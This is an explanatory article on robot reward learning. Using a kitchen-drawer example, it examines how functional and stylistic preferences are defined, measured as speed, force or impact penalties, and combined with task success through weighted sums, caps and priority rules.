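# Stylistic and functional preferences in robot reward learning

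## What a robot does and how it does it

Robot reward learning aims to find out what people want from a robot and express it as a numerical objective that the robot is trained to maximise. People want results, such as an open drawer or a folded shirt, but they also care how the robot achieves them. If an engineer specifies only the result, the robot may achieve it in a way people dislike.

Suppose a robot arm opens the same kitchen drawer twice. The first time, it yanks the handle, which reaches a peak speed of 1.2 metres per second, and the drawer slides 40 centimetres and hits its end stop after 0.6 seconds. The second time, it opens the drawer gently over three seconds and never moves the handle faster than 0.2 metres per second. (The numbers are illustrative.) Both attempts end with the drawer open. Someone who only wants a spoon may not mind how the arm opened it, but other people will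 mind a great deal.

### A reward for the drawer

Each attempt is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A state is what the robot senses at one moment, and an action is the command it sends to its motors. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026), a method for robots with a sense of touch, uses joint angles, camera images and tactile readings as the state and joint velocities as the action. The yank and the slow pull are two trajectories that start alike, finish almost alike and differ in between. The robot's policy, the rule or neural network that picks its next action from what it senses, produces both.

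To train a policy by trial and error, an engineer needs a reward function, a rule that scores what the robot does. The simplest useful one for the drawer has two features, which are measured properties of the trajectory, and two weights, which set how much each feature counts:

R = w1·f1 + w2·f2

Let f1 be 1 if the drawer ends up open and 0 if not, and let f2 be the peak speed of the handle in metres per second. With w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, both attempts score 1, so training does not favour either. If only w2 changes, to −0.5, the same yank scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the same slow pull scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With w2 = +0.5, the yank scores higher, 1.6 to 1.1.

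Zhou and Dragan (2018), in *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style*, used a sum of this kind to make a robot arm look happy, sad or hesitant while it carried an object, put it down or handed it over. They added a style cost to an ordinary cost that favours short, smooth paths (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed). Their features included the average height of the arm's tip and its average distance from the robot's base. For "happy", the weight on height was −0.79, so higher paths had a lower cost. For "sad", the weight on height was +0.42 and the weight on distance was +0.97, which kept the arm pulled in. Such weights only partly show what a style looks like. The actress whose movements inspired the features stretched her arms out when she played happy, but the "happy" weight on distance was only 0.03.

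The same split appears in computer animation. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) gave simulated characters one reward for what they should do, such as reaching a target, and another for how they should move, each weighted 0.5. They found the task reward fairly simple to design but the style reward exceptionally hard, so they learned the style reward from motion clips. *FMP* (2026) also pairs a task reward with a style reward, but for humanoid robots.

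Some recent methods don't learn a reward function. Robledo and colleagues train the policy to imitate demonstrations and give it the style as an extra input. The task and its style are still separate in such a system, but there is no w2 to adjust.

### Where to draw the line

A functional preference concerns whether the robot reaches the task's goal, such as the drawer being open. A stylistic preference, or style, concerns how the robot carries out the task while the goal stays the same, such as opening the drawer gently. In the formula above, f1 represents the functional preference and f2 the stylistic one. In practice, researchers use at least three different rules to distinguish the two, and these rules can classify the same preference differently.

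Robledo and colleagues define a task as what the robot should do, such as push a door, and a style as how it should do it, such as slowly or forcefully. This follows ordinary speech, where the verb and its object name the task and the adverb names the style. But grammar is an unreliable guide to the distinction, because a user could mean the same thing by "open the drawer quietly", which contains an adverb, and "open the drawer and don't wake anyone", which contains what seems to be a second goal.

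In *LIBERO-PeRM*, a simulated benchmark for personalised robots, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the preference leaves the task goal unchanged. Preferences in the benchmark select among trajectories that all complete the task. This is closer to a test one could run, by writing down the success check, collecting the trajectories that pass it, and seeing whether the preference still favours some over others. The yank and the slow pull both pass the check "the drawer is open", so a preference for gentleness is stylistic.

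What counts as the outcome depends on who writes the success check, and the distinction between outcome and manner is hard to apply to some of the benchmark's 37 preferences. Eight concern motion ("slow down", "avoid sudden acceleration") and fourteen concern how a skill is executed ("pick by handle"); nearly everyone would call these matters of manner. The other fifteen come from a user's profile and include a liking for red objects and a wish for double portions. A double portion is surely a different result. Li and colleagues keep the goal formally constant by wording the task instruction broadly enough to cover both outcomes. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but it means that different outcomes can always be said to meet the same goal if the goal is described vaguely enough.

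*FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) starts with a robot that already has a reward function and can do a task such as closing a drawer. Style is then any objective a user adds later, such as closing the drawer slowly or from the right-hand side, as long as the robot can still do the original task. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for assistive robots, likewise adds a preference reward for contact force, speed and number of contacts to each task's reward. This rule is convenient for engineers because the existing reward defines the task. But it also makes the distinction between task and style depend on which objective came first. If the manufacturer had penalised speed from the beginning, closing the drawer slowly would be part of the original task, and a later request to close it quickly would be style.

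The unchanged-goal rule is the most useful of the three, provided that someone writes the goal down first, and does so honestly. A preference is then functional or stylistic relative to that goal, and a motion by itself is neither.

### Four drawers

If the drawer is full of wine glasses, the yank breaks some of them. The owner wants the drawer open and the glasses whole. If f1 only requires an open drawer, the yank succeeds and the preference for gentleness is stylistic, which will seem absurd to the owner. If f1 also requires whole glasses, the yank scores 0 and the slow pull scores 1, even when w2 is zero. The preference for the slow pull is then functional, although the motion is exactly the same.

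The preference has become only partly functional, though. If the glasses survive any opening speed below 0.5 metres per second, slowing from 1.2 to 0.4 makes the difference between failure and success, while slowing further to 0.2 is a matter of style.

Published benchmarks differ on whether success depends on how the robot opens a drawer. In *ManiSkill* (2021), the robot succeeds if it opens the drawer to 90 percent of its range and the drawer then stays still. Its documentation reads, "We do not constrain how the door/drawer is opened." *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) sets a target of 45 centimetres and fails the robot for opening the drawer too fast. In *LabUtopia* (2025), the drawer stores chemical containers, and success requires a smooth pull without extra collisions. In *ForceBench* (2026), Han, Jin and colleagues simulate a drawer whose resistance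 rises as it opens. The robot has to stop at a specified resistance, and it fails if it pulls past the mechanism's limit.

A different *ManiSkill* task may be a better model for the glasses. In it, a robot lifts a bucket of balls onto a platform, and every ball has to stay inside. This checks the result without restricting the motion. A check for broken glass would likewise permit a fast opening that happens to be safe, which a speed limit would forbid. But somebody has to detect the broken glass and, on a real robot, sweep it up.

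If the drawer holds tea towels instead of glasses and a child is asleep in the next room, yanking the drawer open with a bang wakes the child but leaves the contents unharmed. Under the definition above, the wish for quiet is stylistic unless the user makes the child's sleep part of the task. A stylistic preference can still be important. A user can care more about the child than about the drawer, and a large weight on f2 can express that.

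Peak handle speed (f2) is also a poor measure of gentleness when the concern is waking the child. Most of the noise comes from the drawer hitting its end stop, so the robot could move fast for 35 centimetres and brake over the last five. f2 would penalise this trajectory even though it avoids most of the noise. Sudden acceleration endangers the glasses, whereas the impact at the end could wake the child, so two users who both ask for "gently" may need different features, depending on why they ask. Li and colleagues exclude preferences that depend on information from outside the scene, so their benchmark can include "slow down" but not the child as the reason for it. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) records harm, meaning unintended consequences such as collisions, spills and damage, separately from whether the robot completed the task. Waking the child would fit that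 category reasonably well, but the camera would have to cover the next room to record it.

A third user has no glasses and no child and just likes calm movement. This preference is stylistic under all three rules, but it may still matter. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) argues that being correct is not enough for a robot that works around people, because its manner may affect whether they accept it. There is some evidence for this. *ELEGNT* (Hu, 2025) compared expressive with purely function-driven movement in a lamp-like robot across six scenarios, and people found the expressive version more engaging and rated the robot's qualities higher.

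One could object that calmness has a function, since owners switch off robots that startle them. *An Information Theoretic Measure for Robot Expressivity* (2017) goes further and calls the distinction between functional and expressive movement "a bit of a matter of perspective". Its example is a robot that guides people out of a burning building, which should move in a clear, aggressive way so that everyone understands there is an emergency. Communicating the emergency is part of that robot's task, so the objection holds there. It is weaker for the drawer, where one can state the goal and check it without considering how the robot moves.

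The last user wants the drawer open now. This looks like the calm user with the sign of w2 reversed, but speed also tends to enter the task reward unnoticed. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many robot tasks amount to reaching a goal state as soon as possible, and that a very simple reward captures this: −1 for every time step until the robot gets there. At ten steps per second, the yank scores −6 and the slow pull −30, so the reward favours the yank even though a designer may think of it as a reward for the task alone.

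Researchers disagree about whether speed is a functional consideration or a preference. Hu lists time efficiency among the functional considerations, while Li and colleagues list "speed up" among the preferences. Li and colleagues also test a version of that preference in which the instruction never mentions speed and says only that guests will use the food immediately. In that case, opening the drawer late is not much better than leaving it closed. *ManiSkill* sets an explicit deadline, so an attempt that takes more than 200 steps fails, however graceful it is. As with the glasses, there is a threshold, because speed is functional until the robot is fast enough to meet the deadline, and any extra speed is a matter of taste.

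### Why success became the usual measure

Success is easy to check and compare. An observer or a few lines of simulator code can establish whether a drawer is open, and averaging the results gives a percentage that can be used to rank policies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe success rate as the dominant metric in robot learning. Habit explains only part of this dominance. *RoboEval* (2025) argues that success alone is an incomplete measure and adds metrics for fluency, precision and coordination, yet success rate still separated the policies more sharply than any other metric across its tasks.

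Checking whether a robot succeeded is easy only once someone has defined success in detail. Three of Kress-Gazit's co-authors watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it back on the table. Two called it a failure and the third a success. Even under a clear definition, successful attempts can vary a lot. Navasardyan and colleagues assembled 2,301 recorded attempts from 23 sources and found that 38.9 percent of the successful ones involved harm, a retry or both. In a bowl-pushing experiment by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy's smoothest and jerkiest approaches both ended in success.

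## Turning gentleness into something a reward can measure

A reward function is computed from numbers, so an engineer who wants to reward gentleness has to choose a physical quantity to represent it. Every candidate quantity misses some kind of roughness.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast movement of the drawer or arm | Hard pulling on a jammed drawer, which does not move | Joint encoders, which measure joint angles |
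| Acceleration | Jolts that knock over the contents | A steady, crushing grip on the handle | Encoders or an accelerometer |
| Jerk (how fast acceleration changes) | Abrupt starts and stops, twitching | Smooth motion that is simply too fast | Encoders or an accelerometer, plus filtering |
| Contact force | Squeezing, pressing and pulling | Fast movement through free air | Force sensor in the wrist or touch sensors in the fingertips |
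| Impact (how much force rises from one moment to the next) | Knocks and bangs | A large force that builds up slowly | Force or touch sensor with a high sampling rate |
| Noise | Whatever would wake the child | Silent damage | Microphone |

Speed, acceleration and jerk are easy to obtain, because robot arms already measure the joint angles from which a computer can calculate them. But each step of the calculation magnifies measurement errors. Suppose the robot measures the handle's position 100 times a second, with an error of up to 0.1 millimetres. The error in speed is then at most 0.02 metres per second, which is harmless. The error in acceleration can reach 4 metres per second squared, as much as the average acceleration of a yank that gets to 1.2 metres per second in 0.3 seconds. Without filtering, the errors are too large for jerk to be useful, but filtering also hides some of the short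 jolts the engineer wants to detect.

A sensor in a robot's wrist measures how hard the arm pulls on a drawer but not how hard the fingers squeeze the handle, because the two fingers push in opposite directions and their forces cancel. *Tabero* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for gentle grasping, puts a touch sensor in each fingertip and computes two quantities. Grip force is twice the smaller of the two inward forces, and applied force is the net force on the object. If each finger presses inward with 15 newtons, the grip force is 30 newtons and the applied force is zero. For both quantities, *Tabero* reports the average during contact and the average of the top 5 percent of readings, which captures short spikes without depending on a single reading.

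How much force counts as gentle depends on the object. In experiments with a robot hand, *ReForce* (2026) sets the limit at 1.0 newton for a paper cup and 3.0 newtons for tongs. It bases these limits on repeated trials and sets them to avoid visible deformation or unsafe contact. An attempt also fails if three or more fingers never touch the object, so a robot cannot pass by barely holding it.

### Why cameras reveal little about force

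A camera can't show how hard a gripper is squeezing a rigid handle, because the handle looks the same under a light grip and a crushing one. In Wu and colleagues' simulator, the gripper behaves like a spring. Once the fingers have closed on an object, the grip force is roughly the gripper's stiffness times the gap between the controller's target width and the width at which the object stops the fingers. With a gap of 5 millimetres, a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre gives 10 newtons and a stiffness of 200 gives 1 newton, though the fingers are in the same place both times. A paper cup would buckle visibly under the stronger grip, but the camera would show this only once the cup was already damaged.

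Wu and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model (a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions) on simulated grasps with instructions such as "firmly" and "gently". The policy learns by imitating recorded grasps, without a reward function. With touch sensing, "gently" cut the average grip force from 31.3 to 8.5 newtons, while the success rate fell from 87 to 79 percent. In a version without touch sensing, the force fell only from 35.8 to 34.6 newtons.

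That comparison is unfair to the version without touch, which could only tell the gripper to open or close and so could not squeeze less. Another of their comparisons, on a harder set of very light grasps, is more informative. One policy received no touch readings as input but learned from touch-sensor data to output target forces, which a controller with force feedback carried out. The word "gently" cut its grip from 30.4 to 3.1 newtons, and it succeeded in 45 percent of the gentle grasps, against 52 percent for the best policy with touch as an input. So a policy can choose a sensible force from camera images alone, provided that force sensors supply the training data and the feedback. But a reward for gentleness has to score the force that actually occurred, and a camera can't replace force sensors for that.

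### Speed summed over time is only distance

Even with a perfect sensor, a penalty can fail because of its mathematical form. Training by trial and error maximises the reward summed over all time steps, so a penalty on speed also becomes a sum. Suppose the robot opens the drawer by 0.40 metres at a constant speed v. This takes 0.40/v seconds, and the speed summed over that time is

v × 0.40/v = 0.40

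for every v. The fast pull incurs a larger penalty at each moment but for fewer moments, and the two effects cancel exactly. They also cancel when the speed varies, as long as the drawer never moves backwards, because speed summed over time is just the distance travelled. Multiplying the penalty's weight by a thousand would not help.

Squaring the speed does help:

v² × 0.40/v = 0.40·v

The squared-speed penalty is 0.32 at 0.8 metres per second and 0.04 at 0.1 metres per second, so it is now eight times larger for the fast pull. Summing v to the power p over the 0.40-metre pull gives 0.40·v^(p−1), so any p above 1 penalises slower pulls less. At p = 0 the penalty is the time taken, which favours faster pulls, like the reward of −1 per time step described earlier. Squaring speed also discourages bursts. If the robot has one second to open the drawer, a steady 0.4 metres per second gives a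 penalty of 0.16, while half a second at 0.8 followed by a rest gives 0.32.

Many training algorithms also discount the future, multiplying each reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Discounting breaks the tie for plain speed. With a factor of 0.99 and 20 steps per second, the summed speed is 0.38 for the pull at 0.8 metres per second and 0.27 for the pull at 0.1, so the slow pull comes out 0.11 ahead. But if opening the drawer earns a reward of 1, discounting reduces that reward to 0.90 for the fast pull and 0.45 for the slow one, so the fast pull scores much higher overall when speed and the drawer reward have equal weights.

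A squared penalty can still fail to favour slowness if the duration is fixed. Zhou and Dragan combined their style costs with an ordinary cost, the sum of the squared distances between successive arm positions. In their experiments every trajectory had ten positions, equally spaced in time. The ordinary cost therefore favours a short path and an even pace, but it is the same whether the ten positions take one second or ten.

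### What engineers have written for drawers

The reward for a drawer-opening task in Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, explicitly addresses style. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) reprints the code. Most of it rewards the robot for bringing its gripper to the handle, lining it up, putting one finger above the handle and one below, and pulling the drawer out. Under the comment "prevent bad style in opening drawer", a rule replaces the entire reward with −1 if either finger is too far past the handle along one axis. The rule is presumably there to stop the robot from hooking the drawer instead of gripping it. It doesn't take speed into account, so it doesn't penalize the robot for yanking the drawer open with well-placed fingers.

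The Isaac Gym reward includes a squared penalty on the robot's commands, but not on the drawer's motion. This penalty discourages large commands and may slow the arm down, but other terms encourage speed. In the version that Lee and colleagues reprint, the robot receives its bonuses for an open drawer at every time step until the time limit, so it collects more by opening the drawer sooner.

*Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, which uses the Habitat simulator, counts an attempt to open a drawer as failed if the drawer moves 10 centimetres or more in a single time step. This limits the drawer's speed, but the limit depends on the length of a step. A drawer yanked open at 1.2 metres per second moves 12 centimetres per step at ten steps per second, which fails, but only 4 centimetres per step at thirty steps per second, which passes. The rule does not apply to closing,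 although people complain about slammed drawers too.

Two other penalties in the same work have the form that the derivation above warns against. While opening a drawer, the robot pays for the absolute speed of its wheeled base, which over a whole attempt amounts to a charge for distance driven and angle turned. For picking up objects, an attempt fails once the accumulated collision force exceeds 5,000 newtons. A hundred steps of pressing with 50 newtons use up that allowance just as a single blow of 5,000 would, though the two are hardly equally gentle. (Picking also carries a penalty on the current collision force. The drawer-opening reward has no force term at all.)

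*ManiSkill* originally penalised the drawer's speed only in the last stage of the task, once the drawer was open far enough, so that the scene would be still at the end. The current version of the task, in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.mobile_manipulation.open_cabinet_drawer*, has no speed penalty. An attempt succeeds only if the drawer has nearly stopped, at no more than 0.1 metres per second, but the detailed reward used for training is 5 for any sufficiently open drawer, whatever its speed.

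### Penalising impact

In 2019, when touch sensing was rarer in robot learning, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, based a penalty on what a robot hand felt. They defined impact as the increase in sensed force from one time step to the next:

m = max(0, next force − current force)

Penalising m directly would repeat the mistake with summed speed. If the force rises from 0 to 5 newtons without dipping, the increases add up to 5 whether the rise takes one step or a hundred. Huang and colleagues avoided this with a curve that makes small impacts nearly free:

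penalty = m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

Jumping to 5 newtons in one step now costs 4.99, while getting there in five steps of 1 newton costs 0.60 in total.

They tested the penalty on a five-fingered hand, both simulated and real, that had to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force. With only the task reward, the simulated hand learned quickly but struck the block hard. With the impact penalty added, it learned to avoid touching anything, because contact led to penalties long before it led to a success.

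They addressed this by adding a curiosity bonus. A second model learned to predict the impact penalty, and the robot hand earned the bonus when the prediction was wrong, provided the penalty was small. This encouraged the hand to explore light touches rather than hard ones. It then learned the task as fast as it had without any penalty, and with much smaller impacts. A bonus for wrong predictions of the hand's movement in general did not work, because it led the hand to try unusual poses that involved little contact.

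In a second task, the block "broke" if any impact exceeded 3 newtons, so keeping impacts below that threshold became a functional requirement, like the care needed for the wine glasses. Simulated policies trained on the task reward alone broke the block a few times, then avoided it and never learned the task. Policies trained with the impact penalty and curiosity as well did learn it, which suggests that a graded penalty can help a robot meet a functional requirement when the task reward only reflects breakage. On the real hand, too, this combination was the only one that learned effectively, though each method had just three training runs. The experiments used a single block and no camera, and the measure ignored total force, so a hand that slowly built up to 50 newtons would have counted as gentle.

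Recent work applies force penalties to more ordinary tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) found that, in a simulated pushing task, robots trained without force or touch readings could reach the goal by shoving the object hard or rolling it. Adding reward terms for touch and for wrist force, with a 50-newton threshold on wrist force, made this behaviour much rarer and raised the success rate. *Gentle Manipulation Policy Learning via Demonstrations from VLM Planned Atomic Skills* (2025) trains short skills, each with a force penalty in its reward, and also rewards the robot for staying in contact with the object, which is a simpler way than curiosity to keep it from avoiding touch.

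Other successors have no reward function. *Tactile-Conditioned Diffusion Policy for Force-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that most imitation methods don't control force directly, so it simply results from the gripper commands. In its method, people demonstrate tasks with a handheld gripper that contains a touch sensor, and the policy learns to output a grip force along with the gripper's position and width. Wu and colleagues' policy also has no reward function. When they trained it on gentle grasps at a tenth of the firm setting instead of a quarter, the average gentle grip fell to 3.7 newtons, but the robot succeeded only 52 percent of the time. If a reward function penalized grip force, the weight of the penalty would determine how many dropped objects to accept in exchange for a lighter grip.

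### Hand-designed features or a neural network

An engineer can list the physical quantities that might matter for gentleness, but it is harder to know what to measure for hesitation. An alternative to choosing features by hand is to give a neural network the raw trajectory and train it to extract them. Zhou and Dragan compared the two approaches.

Besides the height and distance features described earlier, the hand-designed costs used the tilt of the arm's tip. The cost for "hesitant" also used the speed between each pair of successive positions, nine speeds in all. The small network, which had two hidden layers, received each position, its number in the sequence and the previous position. Both kinds of cost were learned from people's choices of which of two trajectories better expressed the style. There were only 16 such choices for "happy" and "sad" and 15 for "hesitant".

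Zhou and Dragan then ran two online studies, using start and end positions absent from training. In the first, 60 people rated how happy, sad or hesitant each motion looked. In the second, 30 people ranked motions in different styles from most to least happy, sad and hesitant, which tested whether they could recognise the intended style. Both learned costs clearly beat the unstyled baseline in both studies, but neither cost was conclusively better than the other. When people had to pick a single best motion, they favoured the hand-designed features for "happy" and "sad" and the network for "hesitant". In the hesitant style, the features made the arm slow down near the goal, whereas the network made it start slowly and then speed up.

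A near-tie after so few choices is a good result for the network, although it relied on extra training examples. Zhou and Dragan created these by rotating each pair of trajectories about the vertical axis, because the network otherwise adapted too closely to particular start and goal positions. The hand-designed features didn't need this, because the people who chose them had picked quantities, such as height and distance from the base, that don't change when the whole motion rotates. The network also received only position data, so it could not have learned a preference about grip force.

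### Styles that depend on the past

Most of the rewards above score each step and add up the scores. A score that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state is a Markov reward, the kind that standard training methods assume. Huang and colleagues' impact penalty is a Markov reward because the touch readings are part of the state. But some styles depend on what happened earlier, and a Markov reward cannot always express them.

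Suppose a robot will open the same drawer twice and can grip the handle at its left end (L) or its right end (R). The owner wants it to use each end once, so that the handle wears evenly. LR and RL are therefore good, and LL and RR are bad. Each time, the drawer starts closed and the arm starts at rest, so the state is the same. Let r(L) and r(R) be the rewards for the two grips. For LR to beat LL, r(R) must exceed r(L). For RL to beat RR, r(L) must exceed r(R). Both conditions can't hold. Adding a clock to the state, so that the second opening can have its own rewards, leads to the same contradiction, because the right choice the second time depends on the first.

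Adding the missing fact to the state fixes this. If the state includes which end the robot used last, the reward can be −1 for using that end again and 0 otherwise.

Measuring smoothness requires a smaller change to the state. If the state contains only positions, a reward that compares one state with the next can compute speed but not acceleration or jerk, because acceleration takes three positions in a row and jerk takes four. The reward can compute acceleration if the state also includes the current speed, and jerk if it also includes the current acceleration. For a steady rhythm, such as wiping a table with one stroke per second, the state has to include the time since the last stroke.

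Peak handle speed, the feature in the first drawer formula, needs memory too, because a maximum is not a sum of per-step scores. The state can store the highest speed so far, and the reward can penalize the robot only for the amount by which it exceeds that record. Without discounting, the total penalty is then 1.2 for the yank and 0.2 for the slow pull, however long each one takes.

Zhou and Dragan's costs for "hesitant" used pairs of successive positions and their place in the sequence. These inputs were enough to capture "slow at first, faster later", but would not be enough for "pause once, wherever you like", which requires a record of whether the arm has already paused.

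Adding history enlarges the state, which usually means the robot needs more practice. The policy also has to receive the same information as the reward, because a robot with no record of which end of the handle it used last can only guess. Designers also have to decide in advance what history to include, unless a learned reward model takes the whole trajectory as input.

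## Combining success and style in one objective

With discounting, a reward for success alone favours fast movement, because the robot gets more reward the sooner the drawer is open. Suppose an open drawer is worth 1 and every second of delay multiplies this by 0.95. Opening the drawer by 0.40 metres at 0.8 metres per second takes half a second and scores 0.95^0.5 = 0.975. At 0.1 metres per second it takes four seconds and scores 0.95^4 = 0.815. The best policy is therefore the fastest one the motors allow, even though the reward has no term for speed.

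An engineer who wants the slow pull has to outweigh the discount. One way is to subtract λ times the summed squared speed, which comes to 0.32 for the fast pull and 0.04 for the slow one. (Leaving this penalty undiscounted keeps the arithmetic simple.)

| Behaviour | Score | λ = 0.2 | λ = 5 | λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pull | 0.975 − 0.32λ | **0.911** | −0.625 | −7.025 |
| Slow pull | 0.815 − 0.04λ | 0.807 | **0.615** | −0.185 |
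| Drawer left shut | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The slow pull scores higher than the fast one once λ exceeds 0.160/0.28, or about 0.57, and higher than leaving the drawer shut until λ reaches 0.815/0.04, or about 20.4. Below this range the robot pulls the drawer fast, and above it the robot leaves the drawer shut because staying still is the gentlest option.

The ends of this range depend on details unrelated to the user's taste. With a discount of 0.99 per step at 20 steps per second, the range narrows to between 1.6 and 11.2. If the engineer switches from metres to centimetres per second, the squared speeds grow by a factor of 10,000, and λ has to shrink by the same factor to keep the same trade-off.

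A weight that suits a trained robot can keep an untrained one from learning. Suppose λ = 5 and, early in training, only one slow pull in ten opens the drawer, while all ten incur the penalty. The average score is then about 0.08 − 0.20 = −0.12, so the robot scores higher by not trying. Huang and colleagues' simulated hand learned to avoid the block for the same reason.

### A budget for preferences

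The weighted sum is the simplest of four common ways to combine success and style. An engineer can also put a hard limit on roughness, give success strict priority, or count style only when the task succeeds.

*Assistax* uses a weighted sum of task and preference rewards in five simulated care tasks, including feeding, scratching an itch and brushing teeth. A robot arm works with a simulated person who can move an arm or the head to help.

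The speed term of the preference reward is 1 while the arm's tip moves within the person's preferred range, by default 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second. Outside the range it is

exp(−(v − c)² / 2w²)

where v is the speed, c the middle of the range and w half its width. The term drops from 1 to 0.61 as soon as the speed leaves the range, and to 0.04 at 0.20 metres per second. The force term has the same form, with a default range of 1.5 to 3.5 newtons. The contact term is a small penalty for each new touch after the first, which discourages poking.

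Each simulated person also has weights for how much they care about each term. *Assistax* rescales these weights so that the positive terms always add up to the same maximum, the preference budget. Giving more weight to force therefore leaves less reward for speed but doesn't change the task's share. The stated budget is 40 to 50 percent of the maximum reward per step. In the published maximum scores, preferences make up half of the combined total for scratching and bathing. For the other three tasks, they equal 40 percent of the task's maximum, or about 29 percent of the combined total.

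A budget fixes the scale problem but doesn't remove the conflict between the objectives. The toothbrushing task rewards a force of 1 newton, which is below the default preferred range. The conflict is mild, because pressing with 1.5 newtons reduces the task's force factor by only about 9 percent. A more serious weakness is that the speed term rewards the robot whether or not it is helping anyone. Under the formula, an arm moving through empty air at 0.1 metres per second receives the term's full value.

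When the robot and the simulated person learned together, *Assistax* found no meaningful difference between normalised scores with and without the preference rewards. Adding these rewards apparently did not make learning much harder, although in a combined score a gain on preferences can offset a loss on the task.

*Assistax* trained robots with five simulated people, chosen because they put the most weight on speed, and tested the robots with 625 others. Scores fell significantly with these unfamiliar partners, almost entirely because the robots adapted poorly to new preferences. The robots received each partner's preferred ranges and weights as input, but their training was not varied enough for them to learn how to use this information. The drop was considerably smaller when training included more partners or a random selection of them. All the partners were simulated, so the experiment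 does not test whether real people would feel better cared for.

### Compromises that no weight can reach

Suppose a robot has three ways to deal with the drawer, each scored from 0 to 1 for promptness and for quiet. It can open the drawer at once with a bang (1, 0), open it at a moderate pace with a light knock (0.45, 0.45), or leave it shut (0, 1). A parent with a sleeping child might well choose the moderate option.

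No weighted sum of promptness and quiet will select the moderate option, which scores 0.45 on each. If promptness has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, the moderate option always totals 0.45w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45. The other two options total w and 1 − w, and one of these is always at least 0.5. As w passes 0.5, the robot switches directly from the silent option to the prompt, noisy one. The moderate option could win at some weight only if its two scores added up to more than 1.

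All three options are Pareto optimal, which means that no switch between them improves one score without lowering the other. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when policies are deterministic, meaning that they always take the same action in the same situation. If policies may randomise, weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, but the moderate option is no longer one of them. A robot that tosses a coin between the bang and the shut drawer averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the moderate option on both scores, even though the parent still gets either a bang or a shut drawer every time.

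The same gap appears in the drawer example once the robot can choose any speed. If the pull takes T seconds, its score is 0.95^T − 0.16λ/T. As λ rises, the best pull slows smoothly, from about 1.9 seconds at λ = 1 to 6.6 seconds at λ = 10 and 17.5 seconds at λ = 40. At a λ of about 45, the best pull takes 19.5 seconds and scores zero. Above that, the robot stops opening the drawer. A 30-second pull is also Pareto optimal, but no value of λ makes it the best choice. Few people want to wait that long, but someone raising λ to make the robot slightly gentler would find that it suddenly stops working.

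Non-linear rules can find the missing compromises. Qiu and colleagues favour Tchebycheff scoring, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall of any score from its ideal. With equal weights, it selects the moderate option, whose largest shortfall is 0.55, compared with 1 for both the bang and the shut drawer.

With such rules, scoring the average outcome can give a different result from averaging the scores of individual attempts. *gTLO* (2022), a non-linear learning method, also draws this distinction. Suppose the score is the lower of promptness and quiet. The coin-tossing robot's average outcome, (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.5 and beats the moderate option. But each of its attempts scores 0, so its average score is 0, compared with 0.45 for the moderate option. The parent experiences individual attempts, so averaging their scores is the better choice here.

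Non-linear rules are also harder to train with. Standard methods rely on total reward being the sum of the reward so far and the reward still to come. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this no longer works under a non-linear rule, so its learner has to take into account the reward it has already collected. Experimental results are mixed. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), the Chebyshev rule (another spelling of the same name) found compromises that weighted sums missed, but it did better in one experiment and worse in another. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports practical failures, including very noisy training signals, when building non-linear rules into a standard training algorithm.

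### Limits, priorities and gates

A hard limit replaces the weight with a threshold:

maximise success, subject to style cost ≤ c

If the engineer caps the summed squared speed at 0.08, the robot opens the drawer at 0.2 metres per second, because 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08. It won't go any slower, since the discount still makes opening the drawer sooner worth more, and moving more gently than the cap requires earns no extra reward. A cap therefore suits a requirement with a real threshold, such as a speed above which the wine glasses break, better than a general preference for calm movement.

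A limit can also be impossible to meet. If a swollen drawer needs 40 newtons to move and the limit is 30, no permitted policy opens it. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) note in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that constraint methods require knowing in advance what level is attainable. Many of these methods also limit only the average cost. A robot that makes six slow pulls and then one yank averages (6 × 0.04 + 0.32)/7 = 0.08, which satisfies the cap. Other methods limit the worst outcomes instead, which is closer to what the owner of the glasses wants.

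Strict priority puts success first and uses style only to choose among the policies that succeed best. Skalse and colleagues define it with a tolerance ε:

1. Keep every policy whose success score is within ε of the best possible.
2. Among those, choose the policy with the best style score.

With a discounted success score and ε = 0, only the fastest pull passes the first step, so style has no effect. If 0.8 metres per second is the fastest possible speed, ε = 0.1 lets the robot take about 2.6 seconds and ε = 0.2 about 5 seconds. The tolerance serves the same purpose as λ but is easier to interpret, because it is how much of the success score the user would give up for style. The engineer could also count any opening before a deadline as a full success. All pulls that met the deadline would then tie, and the robot could choose between them by style even at ε = 0. But measured success rates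 rarely tie, so without a tolerance, a robot that yanks and succeeds 99.1 percent of the time beats a gentle one that succeeds 99.0 percent of the time.

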